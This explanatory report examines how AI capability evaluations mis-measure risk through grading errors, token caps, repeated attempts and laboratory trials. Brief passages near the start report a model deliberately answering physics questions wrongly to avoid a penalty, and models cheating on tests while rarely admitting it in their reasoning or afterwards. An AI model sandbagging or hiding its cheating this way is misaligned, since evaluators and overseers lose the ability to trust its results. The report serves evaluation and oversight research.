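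Transcripts also help evaluators find failures unrelated to the answer key. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI explains that it uses them to find faulty tools and faulty tasks as well as cheating. Another case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reports refusals and tool faults. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. Without the written reasoning, deliberate wrong answers would look like ignorance of physics.

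A developer doesn't have to read every transcript to correct a score. Let *f* be the share of marked failures that turn out to be correct, and *g* the share of passes that turn out to be false. Then

*p* = *S*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *S*)*f*

Suppose a model scores 77%. Reviewers read a random 50 of its failures and 50 of its passes, and find that 29 of the failures were correct and none of the passes were false. The corrected estimate is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.58, or about 90%. Sampling error on the failures adds an uncertainty of about three points either way. The passes add more uncertainty, because finding no false ones among 50 is still compatible with a false-pass rate of nearly 6%, which would lower the score by more than four points.

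Reviewers need to sample both passes and failures, because checking passes for cheating can only lower the score and checking failures for grading errors can only raise it. A developer arguing that its model lacks a dangerous capability has a reason to check only the passes, since each success it finds wrongly marked as a failure weakens its case.

Reviews can also miss cheating. AISI found that the models it tested often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. When AISI asked models about their conduct afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking a model whether it cheated cannot replace reading what it did.

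Most large reviews use AI models to read transcripts, which brings back the problem of unreliable graders. CAISI combines the confidence scores of several reviewer models, and people confirm the cases that CAISI reports as successful cheating. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing the task, so a model can be useful for reviewing tasks that it would perform poorly itself. That seems reasonable for obvious shortcuts, but it is less convincing when the reviewer must decide whether an unusual biological answer is right, because this requires the same knowledge as the experts who wrote the key.

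Testers can measure part of the problem by planting loopholes whose use they can reliably detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this with the command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, so that a program could count the cheating without a human or AI judge. Testers can use planted loopholes to measure how readily a model cheats, and they could use the same runs to count the cases their transcript readers miss. Planted loopholes don't expose the ones that designers left by accident, so reviewers still have to look for those.

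## How much capability does a limited budget of tokens and attempts hide?

Even when every answer is graded correctly, a failed run shows only that the model did not succeed within the tokens and attempts the testers allowed. An attacker can often buy more of either.

### From one try to many

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

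pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A 5% chance per try becomes 40% in ten tries and 92% in 50.

The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model averages 5% on a set of tasks because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. It would still score 5% with fifty tries per task. Testers therefore have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

They also have to estimate *p*, usually from *n* runs of which *c* succeeded. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, point out. The curve of pass@k flattens as *p* rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the result by more than an equally lucky one raises it. Their estimator avoids this:

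pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* of the *n* recorded runs, picked at random, are all failures. With one success in ten runs, five runs picked at random include the success half the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simple formula with *p* = 10% gives 41%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the estimator: the runs are independent, and *n* is reasonably large compared with *k*. The estimator can't calculate pass@50 from ten runs. Outside the test, attempts may not be independent, because a failed attack on a real company may alert its defenders and make the next attempt harder.

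### What a row of failures can rule out

If no run succeeds, both formulas give zero for every *k*, which is misleading. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail every run in about one of 20 ten-run tests, so ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 26%. For *n* failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of success in ten tries at that rate |
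|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5.8% |

Meta gave its models ten attempts at each hacking exercise. If a model failed all ten, an attacker who also made ten attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding. To bring that limit below 5%, Meta would have needed almost 600 attempts at the exercise, all of them failures.

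Failures pooled across several tasks limit a model's average success rate more tightly than its rate on any one task. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, its average success rate is at most about 1.5%, though its rate on any single task could still be as high as 26%.

### Scores as a curve

McFadyen and colleagues measured how scores change with the token budget. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five tests from mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. They also used AISI's existing data from two hacking tests, which brought the totals to seven tests and 12 models. Depending on the test, a run could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary by the model. (Models could also submit more than one answer, which affects scores in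 its own right.)

For each run *i*, the researchers recorded its final score *sᵢ* and the number of tokens *κᵢ* it had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

*Sᵢ*(*t*) = *sᵢ* if *κᵢ* ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise

The success curve is the average of *Sᵢ*(*t*) over all runs. Suppose five runs each have a cap of 50 million tokens, and three of them succeed, after 2, 8 and 40 million tokens. The curve rises to 20% at 2 million tokens, 40% at 8 million and 60% at 40 million. With a cap of 10 million, the testers would have reported 40% instead of 60%.

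One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget, provided the model would not have worked differently under a tighter limit. The score can never fall as the budget grows, because a run keeps credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one.

McFadyen and colleagues compared their budgets with those other testers typically use. Some published limits were in minutes or turns, so the team checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached those limits. The last column of this table divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled.

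| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
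| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | less than 0.1 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench was small because its budget rose by only about a third. Per doubling of the budget, its scores climbed almost as fast as those on FrontierMath. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had levelled off, but only because its typical budget was already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two programming tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference.

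The two large gains are rough figures. They varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, a token cap probably hides more capability in hacking tests than in biology tests, where a model usually can't find out whether its advice would work. None of the seven tests covered biological weapons, so this is a guess.

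### Late successes on hacking tasks

McFadyen and colleagues classed all ten models with data on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag exercises as still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. A model qualified if its score over the last doubling of tokens was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase. This threshold is low, since each model made 355 runs and two successes during that doubling would be enough to meet it.

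Other results suggest that late successes are fairly common. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. At that rate, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens adds as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but takes 25 times as many extra tokens. The pattern must eventually end because no model can score above 100%. AISI also says its samples were too small to estimate exact success rates.

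A larger token budget also improved results on a longer task, The Last Ones, which is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. The 59% seems to be a relative gain in steps completed, because Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps and 59% more would be 15.6, close to the 16 it later reached with a larger budget.

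No model that AISI had tested finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had set a cap of 10 million tokens and counted only completed attacks, Claude Mythos Preview would have scored zero, the same as GPT-4o.

### Why long tasks fail first

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR. Token use grows as a power of human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

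Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens. By this rule, a 20-hour task would need between 16 million and 40 million. Under a cap of 5 million, even an excellent model could make two full attempts at the short task but would run out of tokens on the long one, so its failure there would not be evidence about its skill.

Because AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task, wasted effort is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the data vary a lot around the trend, which excludes tasks that no agent has solved. A future model might also do the same work with fewer tokens.

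### Why newer models lose more

A weak model fails most long tasks whatever its budget, so a cap barely lowers its score. The cap lowers a stronger model's score more, because it ends runs that would have succeeded later.

AISI expresses this as a time horizon, which is the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A low token cap therefore makes individual models look weaker and progress look slower.

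McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern on the capture-the-flag exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where newer models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, a model's release date made almost no difference to this gain. There is therefore good evidence that tests with limited token budgets understate hacking ability more for newer models, but testers can't assume the same for every capability.

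The amount of capability a token cap hides also can't keep growing on the same set of tasks, because the tasks eventually become too easy for the cap to matter much. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest capture-the-flag exercises every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the last one every time once AISI removed the cap.

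### One long run or several short ones

An attacker with a fixed token budget can use it on one long run or divide it among several short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The attacker could use 50 million tokens for one long run or for 25 short ones.

If each short run has a 5% chance of solving any task, at least one of the 25 will succeed 72% of the time, and splitting the budget is much better. But if the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and runs out of tokens on the rest, 25 short runs still solve only 5%. The better choice depends on whether short runs fail by chance or because they run out of tokens.

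McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on their five non-hacking tests, using the same total number of tokens for each.

| Test | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
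| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

HealthBench, where a larger budget for a single run had added almost nothing, gained the most from separate runs. A flat curve for one long run therefore doesn't prove that a model has nothing more to offer. (For this comparison, a HealthBench response counted as a success if it scored above the median.)

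How much of this gain a user would get depends on whether they can recognise a good answer. A hacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but someone given ten different pieces of medical advice may have no way to tell which is right. In biology, pass@10 could therefore overstate what a novice would get from ten tries.

Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The researchers did not make this comparison on the hacking tests, but The Last Ones takes at least 30 million tokens to finish, so ten runs of 10 million tokens would all fail, while one run of 100 million might succeed.

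More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. At the 2% false-acceptance rate from the earlier worked example, a model that can't do a task would have an 18% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, and a 64% chance in 50. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam by having two stronger models re-mark a sample of the answers. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, which could add about half a point over ten tries. Grading errors therefore can't explain the 19-point gain on that test.

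### The attack on HAWK

A determined user might spend far more than any of these tests allow. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. One researcher working with Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

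The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the area of mathematics HAWK depends on. Most of the human input was project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29.

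The 50-million-token runs on AISI's hacking exercises cost about $10 each on average, so $100,000 would pay for around 10,000 of them, which is more than any routine test spends on a single problem.

The model needed encouragement as well as tokens. In a companion project that also cost about $100,000, Anthropic wanted a better attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method. The model at first concluded there was nothing to find and would not seriously try. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and it then rewrote its own harness to search for new ideas. After a few more encouraging messages and a total of one billion output tokens, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. In an ordinary test, the early runs would have counted as failures, and a larger token cap alone might not have changed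 that.

These are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they show what $100,000 can buy but not how often a project with that budget fails. Developers therefore can't use them to get a success rate for the pass@k formula. Anthropic also didn't repeat the HAWK work with smaller budgets to find out how much of the money was necessary.

### Whose budget should a test use?

Few people who might misuse a model have $100,000 to spend on it. If a developer is worried about an amateur working alone, a small budget is the fairer test, because a score from a huge budget would exaggerate the danger. McFadyen and colleagues accept this, saying that the low end of the curve is informative about attackers with few resources and the high end about those with many.

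A low token cap can also make comparisons easier. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time, although it says this understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched downloadable models with earlier closed ones of similar ability, and the matches stayed the same when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens. A small budget may therefore be enough to support the claim that a new model is no better than an existing one, at least when the two are close in ability.

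But token caps are often below what even an attacker with little money could afford. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2. The 100-million-token run would have cost an estimated $46 with the downloadable model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although both got less far than Opus 4.6. On Zero Energy, the much harder network that OpenAI's newest models broke into, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Letting a model run longer also takes no particular technical skill.

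Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and a 5% success rate, the cost per success is $200. Making 50 attempts, which gives a 92% chance of at least one success, would cost $500. If ten attempts all fail, the cost per success is undefined, but it could be as low as $39 given the 26% upper limit on the success rate.

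On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as they raised the token cap. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long ones waste tokens after the model has taken a wrong approach. An attacker who cares about money would choose the cap with the lowest cost per success, so a test with a smaller cap would make the attack look more expensive than it needs to be.

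A developer can publish the success rate at each budget tested, the number of runs per task, and the kind of attacker each budget represents. For example, it could report one score for an individual with $100 and another for a criminal group with $100,000. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

Current reporting falls well short of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on the seven tests, including developers' model reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit and 34 did not report the number of independent runs per task.

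## What changes when a model can see the result of a try and try again?

Ten separate runs give a model ten chances at a task, but the model starts each run knowing nothing about the others. A hacker whose first attack fails usually sees an error message and changes the attack, so the second attempt is better informed. A test can allow more attempts, more information or both, and these affect the score differently.

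### Guessing with and without feedback

Oracle feedback means telling the model after each submission whether it was correct. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has a 25% chance of guessing the answer in one try. If it guesses once in each of two separate runs, it has a 1 − 0.75² = 44% chance of being right at least once, because it may pick the same wrong option twice. With oracle feedback in a single run, it can rule out each rejected option, so its chance of having found the answer rises to 50% after two tries, 75% after three and 100% after four.

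If a test gives credit for any correct submission, a model doesn't need feedback to get a four-option question right. It can submit each option in turn and always earn the mark. Single-answer multiple choice is therefore a poor format for any test that allows repeated submissions.

Multiple-response items are harder to solve by trying every answer. An item with eight statements has 256 possible selections, so two different blind tries have only a 0.8% chance of including the right one. If the model learns only whether each submission is right, it might have to try all 256. If it also learned how many of the eight statements it had judged correctly, it could change its judgment of one statement at a time, see whether the count rose or fell, and reach the exact set within nine submissions.

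### Up to 999 submissions

McFadyen and colleagues measured the two effects separately. On the five non-hacking tests from their study of token budgets, they let six models submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half the runs, the software replied to every submission with the same message, that it had saved the answer. In the other half, it reported whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. On HealthBench, the medical test, it gave a partial score instead. A separate model stopped a run when it found three submissions in a row that meant the same thing.

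The table shows how many points the models gained between their first submission and the best result they reached.

| Test | Gain with neutral message | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Extra submissions helped on every test, even without feedback. Feedback significantly raised the final success rate only on the first two tests. Gains on the other three were also larger with feedback, so it may have had a small effect there, but FrontierMath's 12 problems were too few to show one.

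On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission, both with and without feedback. By the end of their runs, they had found the right answer to about a third of the questions without feedback and about half with it. Without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Feedback did not reduce the number of submissions that successful runs needed, so it seems to have helped mainly by giving the models a reason to keep searching after a wrong answer.

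The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions from this test, so the models could not work through a list of options. Some of the gain could still come from guessing on questions with only a few plausible answers.

Feedback probably mattered less on the programming tests because the models could already run their code and see whether it worked. On Terminal-Bench, feedback still cut the number of submissions the models needed to reach 90% of their total gain from 14 to five.

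On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget also helped more with oracle feedback. It added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it, which average to the overall gain of 11.9 points.

### Which submission should count?

In these runs, a model earned credit if any of its submissions was correct. If the student with the failed spinach experiment asked for help, a model might blame first the enzyme, then compounds from the leaf, and finally the primers. The second answer is correct, so the model would earn full marks, but the student would have three conflicting explanations and no sign of which to believe. The model would get credit for knowing the cause even though it could not tell its correct answer from its mistakes.

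McFadyen and colleagues therefore re-marked the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct repair kept it, so scores did not fall. (This can only be true of the last submission, since the first ones scored 12.7 points below the best.)

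In a small pilot, a model that picked the best submission from each run recovered much of the lost score on some tests. This would be a fairer way to give credit for repeated attempts, because a user could also have a model pick the best one. It is only fair if the selecting model can't see the answer key, since otherwise its choice is another form of oracle feedback.

### Who learns whether an attempt worked?

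McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, for example by running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended questions that need expert judgement. By this standard, it suits hacking tests such as AISI's, which told models when they had completed a task, because an attacker would usually know that anyway.

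A person in a laboratory has to do the experiment before they can tell the model whether its answer worked. This can take days and use up materials, and a failure may not show which step went wrong. A biology test that corrects the model immediately after every answer therefore gives it help that hardly any user could provide. A test with a single submission and no follow-up questions gives it too little feedback, because users can report what happened and ask again.

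### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what novices could do with a model's help when they could repeat their experiments. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

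Participants had five tasks, which together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately (pipetting), grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The tasks used unrelated materials, which did not include any dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. For the DNA task, they could send samples for sequencing every day and get the results within 24 hours.

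The main outcome was completing all three middle tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
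|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells comes close. It is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with AI models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. One significant result among this many comparisons could be luck, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of tasks. However, people with AI models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

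Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress in the trial by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The group with AI models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The 22 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI models would make people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. The models most likely helped modestly, but the result does not rule out no help at all.

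### Why high test scores did not become a clear gain

Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their scores on written biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Several factors could explain why the models' performance on those tests did not lead to a significant gain in the laboratory.

The trial may have been too small. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the three main tasks without AI models and 40.4% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group did. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, raising that rate to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement.

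The study was still large enough to rule out the gain people had expected. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the group with AI models. The researchers had planned for a difference of 21.6 points, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 15. Low statistical power could have hidden only a more modest benefit.

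Another possible explanation is that laboratory work depends on hand skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports this. But hand skills can't be the whole explanation, because more than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. Growing cells was also the task with the strongest evidence that AI models helped.

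The DNA task points to problems with the models' answers. Participants had to work out which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. People with AI models placed their first orders sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at a similar rate.

Written tests could hide this weakness because experts write the questions. A novice may leave out the detail that matters, fail to notice a wrong answer or not know what to ask next. A model can score well on the test and still be of little use to that person.

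The participants may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. People who used more tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial benefit. Struggling participants may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

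Everyone in the trial was a novice, so it can't separate the effect of the test format from the effect of users' skill. Adding a group of trained biologists who used the same models on unfamiliar tasks would help. If the biologists got correct DNA sequences where the novices did not, the problem would more likely be how the novices asked. If the biologists also got wrong sequences, the written tests would have overstated what the models knew.

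The models have also changed since the trial. GPT-5 became available about six weeks into the eight-week trial, and most of the work used older models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a June 2026 model that scored higher than any it had previously tested on three of its four biology knowledge tests. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The newer scores can't replace a new trial, because high scores did not correspond to a clear gain in this one.

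### Laboratory tests of protein designs

In some experiments, professionals rather than novices make and test what a model proposes. In protein design, the usual task is to invent a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, and a laboratory can measure that attachment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports evidence that designs bound to five targets. A Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the numbers. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 bound their target (10.9%), including at least one for each target. The first paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had reported 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't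 establish that GPT-6.2 is the worse designer.

The models succeeded much more often when they started from something that already worked, which gave them part of the solution, as answer options do in a written test. In a second experiment, they redesigned the parts of nanobodies (small antibodies) that attach to a target, and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes a larger test at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview worked for 24 or 48 hours at a time. They had no human input into the designs, but they had a prompt of about 16,000 words, a third of it scientific guidance, and could use open-source design programs. For each target, a model returned 30 designs in order of preference, and two outside laboratories then made and measured them.

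The results give three different success rates for the same work. Of the 1,320 designs with usable measurements, 27% bound. Of the designs that a model had ranked first, 49% bound. The models found at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets, or 93%.

The last figure counts any correct submission, like the scores in the experiment with 999 submissions. It is a reasonable measure here for a company that can afford to make and test about 88 designs per target, because testing shows which ones work. For someone who can afford only one design, 49% is the better estimate. The 27% would apply only to someone who picked designs at random instead of using the model's ranking.

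The models received no laboratory results while they worked. They tested and improved their designs with programs that predict whether two proteins will bind. But these predictions were far from perfectly accurate, and 73% of the final designs the models chose with them did not bind. A test that used the same predictions as its answer key would probably have accepted many designs that fail in a laboratory.

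Even the laboratory measurements were sometimes unclear. The models had designed another 120 proteins for a sixteenth target, but that target clumped together during testing, so neither laboratory could tell whether any had bound to it. One laboratory also failed to produce 61 of the designs and counted them as unsuccessful. Someone ordering a protein would consider that a failure, but it doesn't show whether the design would have bound its target. A model told only that a design had failed might change one that would have bound.

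### Feeding laboratory results back to the model

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory operated by robots to make proteins more cheaply in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 planned a set of experiments, the robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next set. The cost per gram of protein was 40% lower than with the best previous method, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

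According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, the project tested more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds. It shows that a process that includes a model can improve on the best known method, but that comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed. Some of the improvement may have come from testing so many mixtures. To find out, the researchers could have had GPT-5 plan the same number of reactions without seeing any results, a control similar to the neutral message McFadyen and colleagues used.

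The measurements were also easier to learn from than those in the novice trial. Each reaction produced a measured amount of protein, so GPT-5 could compare two mixtures even if both did poorly. A participant in the trial whose cells died knew only that something had gone wrong during several days of work.

R&D World reports that the experiments took six months, which is about a month per round even with robots doing the work.

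## Do the errors make dangerous capability look larger or smaller overall?

Some constraints on a test raise a model's score and others lower it, but most can do either, depending on the circumstances. The table gives each constraint's usual effect, with an example of its size.

| Constraint | Usual effect on the score | Example of its size | What reverses the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues in the answer options | Raises it | Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for blind guessing | A distractor is also correct |
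| Showing the options at all | Raises it | 16 to 17 points for six news chatbots | The open version gives credit for more answers than the list contains |
| All-or-nothing marking | Lowers it | A model that judges 90% of statements correctly scores 43% on eight-statement items | The listed statements give the model ideas it would not have had |
| Credit for each step | Raises it | A run completed 69% of the steps but 43% of the work | The model takes a route the designers did not plan |
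| Narrow or outdated key | Lowers it | An estimated 28 points for one agent on OSWorld's browser tasks | The key also leaves out mistakes that would ruin the work |
| Loose check | Raises it | 32.5 points on CVE-Bench | Testers cancel a pass that took more skill than the task required |
| Cap on tokens or attempts | Lowers it | 11.7 points on FrontierMath | The likely attacker could afford less than the cap allows |
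| Feedback after each submission | Raises it | About 16 points on Humanity's Last Exam | A real user would learn more from a failure than the test reveals |

These figures come from different tests and models, so adding them up would be meaningless. The size of most of these effects also depends on how capable the model is.

### One test, two models

Suppose a developer gives two models 100 four-option questions and 100 agent tasks to carry out on a computer. The weak model knows the answers to 20 of the questions and could finish 5 of the tasks with a realistic budget. The strong model knows 90 of the answers and could finish 80 of the tasks.

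A model that doesn't know an answer still picks it 40% of the time, because the options contain cues. The answer key is wrong on one question in 20, and a model that knows the correct answer loses the mark there. The weak model knows 20 of the 100 answers but scores 51, with 19 marks from knowledge and 32 from the cues. The strong model knows 90 and scores 89.5, with 85.5 marks from knowledge and 4 from the cues.

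The answer key for the agent tasks is narrow, so the grader rejects a fifth of correct solutions. It also accepts 5% of failures. The token cap doesn't affect the weak model's results, because the few tasks that model can do are short, but the cap stops 30% of the runs in which the strong model would have succeeded. That leaves the strong model with 56 real successes in 100 runs. The grader accepts about 45 of them and wrongly accepts about 2 of the other 44 runs.

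| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer | 20% | 90% |
| Score on the questions | 51% | 90% |
| Agent tasks it can finish | 5% | 80% |
| Score on the agent tasks | 9% | 47% |

The test overstates the weak model's capability on both parts. Its estimate of the strong model's capability is about right on the questions but far too low on the tasks. If the developer had set a warning level of 50% for each part, the weak model would have crossed it on the questions, and the strong model would have stayed below it on the tasks.

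The misgrading formula, which combines a false-rejection rate *r* with a false-acceptance rate *a*, gives the point at which the error changes direction. The score equals the true success rate when

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

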